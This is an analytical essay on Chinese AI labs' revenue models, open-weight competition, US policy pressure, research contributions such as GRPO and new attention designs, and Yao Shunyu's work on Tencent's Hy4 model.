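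Custom projects are another explanation. Large Chinese organisations have often wanted a model installed on their own computers and adapted to their needs. Engineers have to redo much of the work for each customer, so sales can't grow much faster than the staff. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu earned RMB 148 million from such installations, or 78% of its revenue. A year later it earned RMB 67 million from them, 7% of a much larger total, while its API revenue grew from RMB 29 million to RMB 825 million.

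Zhipu's custom projects had higher gross margins than its API, and its overall margin fell from 50% to 26.4% as their share shrank. But custom projects don't produce the rapid growth a lab needs to pay for ever larger training runs.

Customers have also come to expect cheap AI because of price wars. In May 2024 Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%, and several rivals made similar cuts. In January 2026 the chairman of Ecovacs, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, named value for money as one of his main reasons for using Alibaba's models. He was speaking on a state television programme that Geopolitechs translated in *A CCTV conversation*.

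Prices moved in both directions in 2026. By the end of August, Zhipu's average API price had roughly doubled, and customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year. This is good evidence that some customers will pay more for a better model, although an average also rises when customers switch to a more expensive model. Zhipu also introduced a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at about a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, wants the next version of its M3 model to cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at launch, and plans to pass on savings through lower prices, according to Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). The labs seem to be charging more for difficult work and less for routine work. This fits Yao's example, because errors in difficult work cost more to repair.

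Free models might be the hardest problem to solve. Once a lab publishes its weights, any cloud company can run the model and undercut the lab's own service. After Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, it handled only about 10% of the model's traffic, Wallstreetcn reported, and other companies running the published weights took most of the rest. But Zhipu said this was because it didn't have enough chips to serve more customers, and those who went elsewhere were often willing to pay.

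### Coding tools and the shortage of supply

Demand for coding tools has grown a great deal since Lin spoke. Zhipu sells a subscription for programmers called Coding Plan. Its new model GLM-5 increased demand about tenfold in February, and Zhipu had to limit new subscriptions to 500 a day. When it fully reopened sales around the beginning of August, they rose more than 15-fold despite a higher price. Some of that rise must have come from people who had been waiting for months, so it is a poor guide to future growth. Moonshot also paused new subscriptions after it released Kimi K3 in July.

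Agents explain much of the increase in token use. A person chatting with a model sends one request and reads one answer. An agent with a programming job may call the model dozens of times to read files, write code, run tests and fix what failed, and it may hand parts of the job to other agents. Caijing's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元，B 端收入占比已升至 80%* (2026) reports that MiniMax's customers used 20 times as many tokens in July as in January. Businesses and developers now provide about 80% of MiniMax's annualised revenue, up from about 30% a year earlier.

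Yao treated weak demand as one of China's two structural constraints. For the start-ups, it mattered less in 2026 than the shortage of chips, because they had to turn away customers willing to pay. Zhipu said in September that its new financing had removed this limit for now, so its sales in the following months should be a better test of how much Chinese businesses will spend.

American restrictions help Chinese labs at home. Yao mentioned in January that people in China might not be able to use Claude, and in ChinaTalk's translation he suggests Kimi or Zhipu's models instead. By his reasoning, businesses want the best model they can get. In China that will often be a Chinese one, so a Chinese lab can charge for offering the best available model even if there are better ones abroad. Zhipu says four of China's ten largest internet companies have already made its GLM their first choice among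 all models. But internet companies employ thousands of programmers who can put a model to use at once, so a smaller manufacturer might not pay as readily.

### Would sending engineers to clients help?

Companies without such programmers might benefit from Yang Qiang's suggestion to copy Palantir, which places its own engineers with clients. The engineers connect the software to the client's records and equipment, find out which decisions it could improve, and stay until the staff use it. Yang compared this to transfer learning, a field he has worked in, where researchers adapt a general solution to a particular case. Palantir's approach would fit Yao's view that using a model well can be worth more than making it smarter.

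The danger is that Chinese labs would go back to custom projects under another name. Whether they do depends on how much of the work for one client the engineers can reuse for the next. Suppose the first hospital takes ten engineers a year. If the tenth takes only two, because the lab can reuse the software it has already built for patient records and appointments, the business can grow quickly. If it still takes ten, the lab has become a consultancy and its best engineers are busy with deliveries, which is what Lin complained about.

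Zhipu is trying something similar with CoWork, in which several agents take on parts of a company's work. It started with cybersecurity, where customers already have budgets and can check whether the AI has found a real weakness. More than 100 security companies have built GLM into their products. Zhipu received more than RMB 1 billion in orders for such work within a month of releasing GLM-5.3, but it has not yet shown how much of that will become revenue or how many customers will renew.

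Alibaba has a cheaper approach for small firms. On the television programme, one of its cloud executives described ready-made packages of speech, language and video models for manufacturers of toys, glasses and headphones. A factory that buys one needs few engineers of its own, and Alibaba doesn't have to send any. These packages probably can't reorganise a bank, but they could reach many thousands of businesses that Palantir's method could never serve profitably. Small firms do buy AI when the use is clear. Cheng (2026), in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*, reports that 100,000 companies now pay for Accio, Alibaba's AI tool for international traders, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

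### Can foreign customers make up the difference?

Many foreign companies already use Chinese models. The chief executive of Airbnb, the American home-rental company, has said that the company relies heavily on the Chinese model Qwen, which Singapore's national AI programme has also adopted. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the Republican chairmen of two US House committees reported in November 2026 that American start-ups and large companies were choosing Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. Their examples included Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

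People had downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times by January, according to the host of the television programme, and MiniMax's video model H3 had over 24 million downloads in little more than three weeks. These downloads bring Chinese labs little money, because a company that runs the downloaded weights itself usually pays the lab nothing. DeepSeek, perhaps the most famous Chinese lab abroad, earned about $10 million a month in the first seven months of 2026. OpenAI's monthly revenue in the third quarter was about 330 times as much.

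Free models can work as advertising. MiniMax argues that open weights get its models into cloud platforms and developers' tools sooner. It also reported that use of its own online service for H3 had grown quickly, and credited the model's reputation and value for money. Alibaba can also make money from a free model by renting out the servers that run it. Neither approach helps much when an American company runs the model in an American data centre.

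Labs have therefore begun to attach conditions to their free models. Kimi K3's licence lets other companies host the model commercially, but a host that has earned more than $20 million in 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was discussing a 30% share of revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Zhipu has signed revenue-sharing agreements with several large Chinese and foreign cloud companies, and expected the first income from them in October.

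A Chinese lab may keep more money from a 30% share of a cloud company's sales than from selling its model itself. If an American cloud company sells $100 of Kimi K3, Moonshot would receive $30 and use none of its own chips. If Zhipu sells $100 through its own API, it keeps about $25 after paying to serve the customer. At its overall margin, MiniMax would keep $18. A lab that is short of chips could therefore fund more research by letting another company serve its customers.

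To earn $5 billion a year from a 30% share, though, a lab would need partners to sell almost $17 billion of its models, a third of OpenAI's annualised revenue. If Moonshot asks for too much, a cloud company can promote another open-weight model with easier terms, and there are now many good ones. Competition among Chinese labs helps them catch up technically, but it also makes it harder for any of them to charge.

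Politics could close part of this market. The House chairmen called American dependence on Chinese models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open-weight models as a replacement. Their recommendations are not law, and the case for a general ban is weaker for downloaded weights than for a service hosted in China, because running the weights on an American server doesn't in itself send any data to China. But a rule for federal contractors could affect much more than government work. A large company that has to avoid Chinese models in one department may find it simpler to avoid them in every department, and large companies are the customers most able to pay for the best model.

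Chinese labs will probably find it easier to sell in countries that have no AI industry to protect and care more about price. Those sales could make a Chinese company the world's most widely used. They would help less with funding the most advanced model, because a lab that attracts customers with low prices has little left to spend on its next model.

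## Do Chinese labs open new lines of research?

Chinese labs have invented several methods that researchers in many countries now use, but most of these make an existing approach cheaper or better. American labs were the first to develop the two approaches that have mattered most, pretraining and reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. Yao's own lab also relied on existing work in 2026. By its own tests, it matched the best Chinese models in less than a year, partly by combining methods that other companies had published.

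### What did Yao think was missing?

In January, Yao complained that Chinese talent gathered around problems someone had already shown to be solvable, rather than around long-term memory or continual learning. He also mentioned that Chinese labs started later than OpenAI and focused too much on leaderboards.

Earlier on the January panel, Yao had explained why an unproven problem is hard to take on. Before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, a researcher could at least picture success as a model's score on a maths test rising from 10 points to 80. Nobody has such a clear picture of success in self-learning. In ChinaTalk's translation, Yao wonders whether it would be a trading system that makes a lot of money, or an answer to a scientific problem that people had failed to solve. A lab that judges its researchers by test scores can't easily reward progress towards self-learning,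 because there is no test for it.

The later start explains less than Yao suggested. Tang Jie said his Tsinghua lab was doing well internationally with graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, two ways of analysing linked data, when it stopped both in 2019 to work on large language models. That was three years before ChatGPT, and it was the kind of bet Yao wanted to see more of. Lin Junyang was working on large models at Alibaba by 2021.

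Yao adds a caveat that labs within each country may differ more than the two countries do. This supports his forecast, because a single bold Chinese lab might be enough for a Chinese company to lead AI, even if most Chinese labs are cautious.

He also weakened his own case at a Tencent conference in June. He said that AI's methods had matured and that good problems were now harder to find than methods, according to the machine translation published as Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026). If so, a company could lead by choosing better uses for known methods, and a new paradigm would matter less than he had said in January. But he told the same audience that China was doing too little frontier exploration, so he doesn't seem to have changed his mind.

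### Who invented reasoning models?

A reasonable test is whether a method gives labs a new way to turn more computing power into more ability, which would open a paradigm, or lets them get the same ability with less computing power, which would improve an existing one.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, opened a new line of research. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to write a long chain of reasoning before it answered. The model got better with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI published the results but not the details of the training method, and it hid the full reasoning from users.

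DeepSeek released R1 four months later, along with the model's weights and a paper on its training. In one experiment, DeepSeek left out the worked examples that labs normally start with. It gave a pretrained model maths and programming problems, checked the final answers automatically and rewarded the correct ones. The model's score on a difficult American school maths competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%, and it began to recheck its own steps without being shown how. This was a real discovery, but DeepSeek already knew from o1 that a reasoning model was possible, so R1 fits Yao's description of Chinese research very well.

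The algorithm behind R1 is more original. DeepSeek published it in February 2024, before o1, under the name GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO then compares each answer's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

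GRPO simplifies PPO, an OpenAI method from 2017. PPO needs a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well each attempt will turn out. GRPO compares answers within a group instead, which makes the second model unnecessary (Dong Daoli, *姚顺雨在混元的取舍*, 2026). American groups soon adopted GRPO too, and the Allen Institute for AI used it for one of its open models. GRPO lets labs do reinforcement learning with less compute, but they were already using reinforcement learning on language models, so it improves an existing paradigm.

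### New designs for attention

Chinese labs have probably contributed most to attention, the part of a model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. A model normally keeps a record of every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them. Both the record and the number of comparisons grow as the text gets longer.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (2024) compresses the record. For example, Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, the page for a model from Yao's team, lists 64 attention heads, which capture different relationships between tokens. If each head stored a key and a value of 128 numbers each, a common size, the model would need 2 × 64 × 128 = 16,384 numbers for each token in every layer. Compression reduces this to 512, plus a small addition for word order, which is about 32 times fewer.

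DeepSeek's sparse attention (2025) reduces the number of comparisons between tokens. A small component that uses little compute scores all the earlier tokens and passes only the most relevant ones to the main attention step. In Hy4, it passes 2,048 tokens, about 0.2% of a million-token text.

Moonshot's Kimi Linear (2025) goes further. Most of its layers keep no record of individual tokens. Each has a table of fixed size, S, which it uses to look up the value v that belongs with a key k. When a new token arrives, the layer corrects part of the table's error:

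new S = S + β × (v − S k) kᵀ

S k is what the table returns for that key, and β sets how large the correction is. Moonshot also gave the model finer control over which parts of the table fade with time. Doubling the length of the text now doubles the work, whereas ordinary attention would quadruple it. But a table of fixed size eventually loses detail, so every fourth layer keeps full attention. Only those layers need a growing record, which saves up to 75% of the memory. In January Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said the design was 6 to 10 times as fast as full attention and the first of its kind to outperform it on long tasks.

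Yang also described how Moonshot used Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, so that its models could learn as much from half as many tokens. Keller Jordan and other American researchers developed Muon. Moonshot contributed a way to keep it stable while training a model with a trillion parameters.

| Method | Earlier work | What the Chinese lab added |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | OpenAI, 2024 | DeepSeek published a recipe and showed that worked examples were unnecessary |
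| GRPO | PPO, OpenAI, 2017 | DeepSeek removed the second model |
| Compressed attention | Heads that share keys and values, Google, 2019 | DeepSeek compressed keys and values together |
| Sparse attention | Fixed patterns, OpenAI, 2019 | DeepSeek trained the model to choose what to read |
| Linear attention | Swiss and American groups, 2020–2024 | Moonshot made it competitive in a large model |
| Muon | Jordan and colleagues, 2024 | Moonshot scaled it up |

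By the test above, every Chinese entry in the table improves an existing paradigm, but the test could miss work that later opens a new one. When Google introduced the Transformer in 2017, one of its main attractions was that it trained faster than the networks it replaced, and that speed later made pretraining on a huge scale practical. If attention that needs less compute lets a model learn a whole job by reading about it, DeepSeek's and Moonshot's designs may turn out to have opened a paradigm too.

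### Who is working on memory and continual learning?

A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Developers can train the model further on new material, but this tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Some of the best-known recent attempts to solve it are American. In November 2025, Google researchers proposed Nested Learning, in which some parts of a model change quickly while others change slowly and preserve older knowledge. In January 2026, a group based mainly at MIT trained a model on its own answers. The model answers a question with a worked example in its prompt, then learns to give similar answers without the example. The model forgets less because the new training text is close to what it would have written anyway.

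DeepSeek published Engram the same month. It gives a model a large table for looking up common sequences of words, so the model doesn't have to work them out each time. The table is memory in a narrow sense, because it doesn't change after training. Tencent has already used Engram in Hy4 flash, a smaller version of Hy4.

Yao's team has concentrated on learning from context, which means using new information in the text a model is reading. In February 2026, the team and Fudan University published CL-bench, a test with 1,899 tasks based on 500 long contexts. The contexts are full of material unlikely to be in models' training data. The best of ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Learning from context doesn't change a model's weights, so the model loses what it has learned when the text is removed. But CL-bench provides a way to recognise success, which is part of what Yao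 had said self-learning lacked. A good test can also start a line of research, as SWE-bench did for programming agents.

The team is also studying continual learning, which it called promising in November, according to Zheng Xutong's *姚顺雨团队回应近百个问题* (2026). In January, Lin had said that Qwen's memory only recalled past events, and that a model didn't seem clever just because it called him by name every time. He thought a breakthrough was at least a year away.

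Chinese labs have been more active in another kind of self-learning, in which models help build models. 字母榜's *Hy4Preview，更“姚顺雨”了* (2026) describes how Zhipu made training tasks for GLM-5.3. One AI agent studied the work of real engineers and turned it into problems, and a second tried each problem to check that it could be solved. Tencent says Hy4's preview version proposed changes to its own training methods and data, ran the experiments and used the results to plan new ones. It also increased the output of the system that serves it to users by 31.8%.

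These gains are useful, but they don't yet amount to a model that keeps improving itself, which would require each round of improvement to make the next more effective. Yao's team said in November that its work was still at an early stage. American labs have published stronger results. OpenAI, for example, reported that its agents completed almost half of a set of short research tasks without help. If self-improving models are the next paradigm, an American lab is probably ahead.

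### How influential is Chinese AI research?

China publishes the most AI research, but the United States still produces more of the most-cited papers. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, China accounted for about 23% of the world's AI publications in 2023. Of that year's 100 most-cited papers, 50 involved American institutions and 34 involved Chinese ones.

Citations are a poor measure of who opens new lines of research. OpenAI published no full account of how it trained o1, so a count of papers misses much of the most important American work. A more efficient attention mechanism may also be cited more than a strange idea that turns out to be important ten years later. Prizes depend more on experts' judgement, and Chinese companies have had some success in winning them. NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, gave a best-paper award in 2025 to a study of attention by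 Alibaba's Qwen team.

### Why are bold projects rare?

Yao blamed the economy, the business environment and culture. Lin pointed to investors who prefer safe things. But a shortage of compute could make people just as cautious without any difference in culture. If each bold idea has a 5% chance of working, a lab that can try 50 has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), while a lab that can try only five has a 23% chance. The director of the second lab would be sensible to choose something proven, even if the researchers were willing to take risks.

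A shortage of compute also makes failure harder to interpret. In a talk at Tsinghua in November, Yao recalled that after inventing ReAct he had tried to train a 13-billion-parameter model to work in the same way. According to Dong, the results were so bad that Yao doubted his judgement as a researcher. He later realised the model may have been too small. A lab without enough chips to repeat an experiment at several model sizes can't see whether the benefit grows or disappears, so it may abandon a good idea.

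Compute can't be the whole explanation, because new lines of research often need little of it to start. Google trained the largest of its original Transformers on eight GPUs in three and a half days, and ReAct's main results required no training. Any large Chinese company could have afforded either.

Products compete with research for people as well as chips. Although Yao wanted more frontier research, he sent the strongest members of his post-training team to improve Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, while Hunyuan's pretraining was still unfinished. He said in June that many engineers hadn't understood the decision and that he had worked very hard to explain it. He wanted to keep Yuanbao's users and earn the product team's trust. He thought the decision had worked, and it may well have been the right one.

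Fast copying, which Yao counts as a Chinese strength, also discourages invention. At Tsinghua he estimated that a lab with a new ability has three to six months before competitors match it and put pressure on its price. The lab has to recover its spending in that time, including the money spent on failed attempts that copiers mostly avoid. American labs face the same problem, but they keep their weights and many of their methods private, a protection that a Chinese lab gives up if it publishes everything.

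DeepSeek shows how much labs can differ. A hedge fund founded and financed it, so it had less need to please outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that compressed attention grew out of one young researcher's personal interest.

### Where do the researchers go?

China educates more leading AI researchers than it employs. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers whose papers NeurIPS accepted in 2022, roughly the top fifth of the field. It found that 47% had earned their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, while 42% worked in the United States. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace looked up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions.

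Most of the people in these figures left China years ago, and the newer labs may depend less on bringing them back. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had studied or worked in the United States.

Researchers who do return, like Yao, bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. This should help Chinese labs build what Yao called shared understanding more quickly. It probably helps them more with copying than with inventing, since returning researchers know most about what their former employers have already done.

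Tang and Lin responded to Yao's worry by saying that younger researchers were more willing to take risks. Tang cited Lin, Yao and Yang Zhilin as examples. Yao and Yang earned their doctorates in the United States, at Princeton and Carnegie Mellon respectively, so they are weak evidence about the people Chinese labs train at home. DeepSeek's staff, most of whom trained in China, are better evidence for Tang's view.

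Tang also expected more from universities, because he thought industry's advantage in GPUs had shrunk to perhaps tenfold. Professors have no customers, so they could pursue ideas that companies avoid.

### What has Yao's own laboratory done?

In June, Yao described the organisation he wanted at Tencent as a balanced triangle. Its foundation side would make pretraining and post-training solid, its product side would make the technology useful, and its frontier side would look for new paradigms.

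His team has made the most visible progress on the foundation. It rebuilt its systems for pretraining and reinforcement learning in February 2026, according to 字母榜's *姚顺雨拒绝想太久* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Unveils Hy4 Preview* (2026) dates the first version of the team's Hy3 model to April, and Willison's *Introducing Hy4 Preview* (2026) dates a version with 295 billion parameters to July. Hy4 appeared as a preview on 28 August and in full on 4 November. It has 770 billion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for any one token. Tencent published the full version's weights on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

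Tencent credits other labs for much of Hy4's design. The sparse attention comes from DeepSeek, a method for reusing its choices between layers comes from Zhipu, and a new way of passing information from layer to layer comes from ByteDance. This supports Yao's diagnosis, because his team built its flagship mainly on ideas that others had tested. Many of those ideas came from Chinese labs, which is also a good sign for China.

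In Tencent's tests, Hy4 performed about as well as its Chinese rivals. In August, 163 of the company's experts compared the Hy4 preview's work on 203 engineering tasks with that of other models, without knowing which model had produced which work. The preview beat GLM-5.3 on 95 tasks and lost on 82, and beat Kimi K3 on 104 and lost on 83. If each task counts as one independent comparison, two equally good models would differ by at least the first margin about one time in three, and by at least the second about one time in eight. Tencent's description of the preview as "slightly ahead" therefore overstates the results a little.

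A later test of 579 financial tasks is better evidence, because 153 of the 213 judges worked outside Tencent. Tencent reports an average score of 3.04 for the full Hy4, 2.97 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and 2.68 for both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. It gives no scores for American models. On Surge AI's tax tasks, Hy4's preview did better than any other Chinese model but passed far less often than Claude Sonnet 5.5.

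Yao has partly followed his own advice about leaderboards. He said in June that test questions tend to be long and precise, while real users write a vague sentence or two and then ask follow-up questions. His team therefore releases previews early to learn what goes wrong. In November, developers on Reddit asked why the team hadn't published Hy4's results on some common tests. The team replied that scores on those tests had reached their ceiling and that it preferred newer, harder ones. This is a fair point, since the preview had scored 92.3% on one of the common tests, a set of advanced science questions called GPQA Diamond.

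But internal tests make it harder for outsiders to check Tencent's progress. *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model* (Dotson, 2026) notes that the company announced gains of 19.1% and 9.8% on two game-development tests without releasing the baseline scores.

In the same Reddit session, the team said that Hy4's post-training still had a lot of room for improvement, and that the hardest habit to correct was overthinking, in which the model finds the answer but reasons for too long. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026) also lists creative writing and readability as weaknesses. One researcher admitted that the team hadn't tested its training data as thoroughly as he wanted before scaling up to Hy4, and compared the successful result to betting all his chips and winning. The gamble took nerve, but the team was scaling up a known method.

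Yao has shown so far that he can rebuild a struggling lab quickly, but there is much less evidence on the frontier side of his triangle. Apart from the work on learning from context, his team has published little that other labs would have to follow. Dong points out that some of OpenAI's most important directions began in small teams, and asks how much room Tencent will give to research whose value nobody can yet explain. Limited access to chips will make that harder. Tencent's managers told investors in November that tighter restrictions on advanced computing would affect training, and that the next Hunyuan model might take longer to arrive.

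Yao told the June conference that AI was a long game, comparable to personal computing in the 1970s (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*). But his January forecast has a deadline. OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018 and released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost four and a half years later. On the same timetable, a line of research that Yao's team began in June 2026 would produce its equivalent of ChatGPT in November 2030, two months before the end of the period he was asked about.
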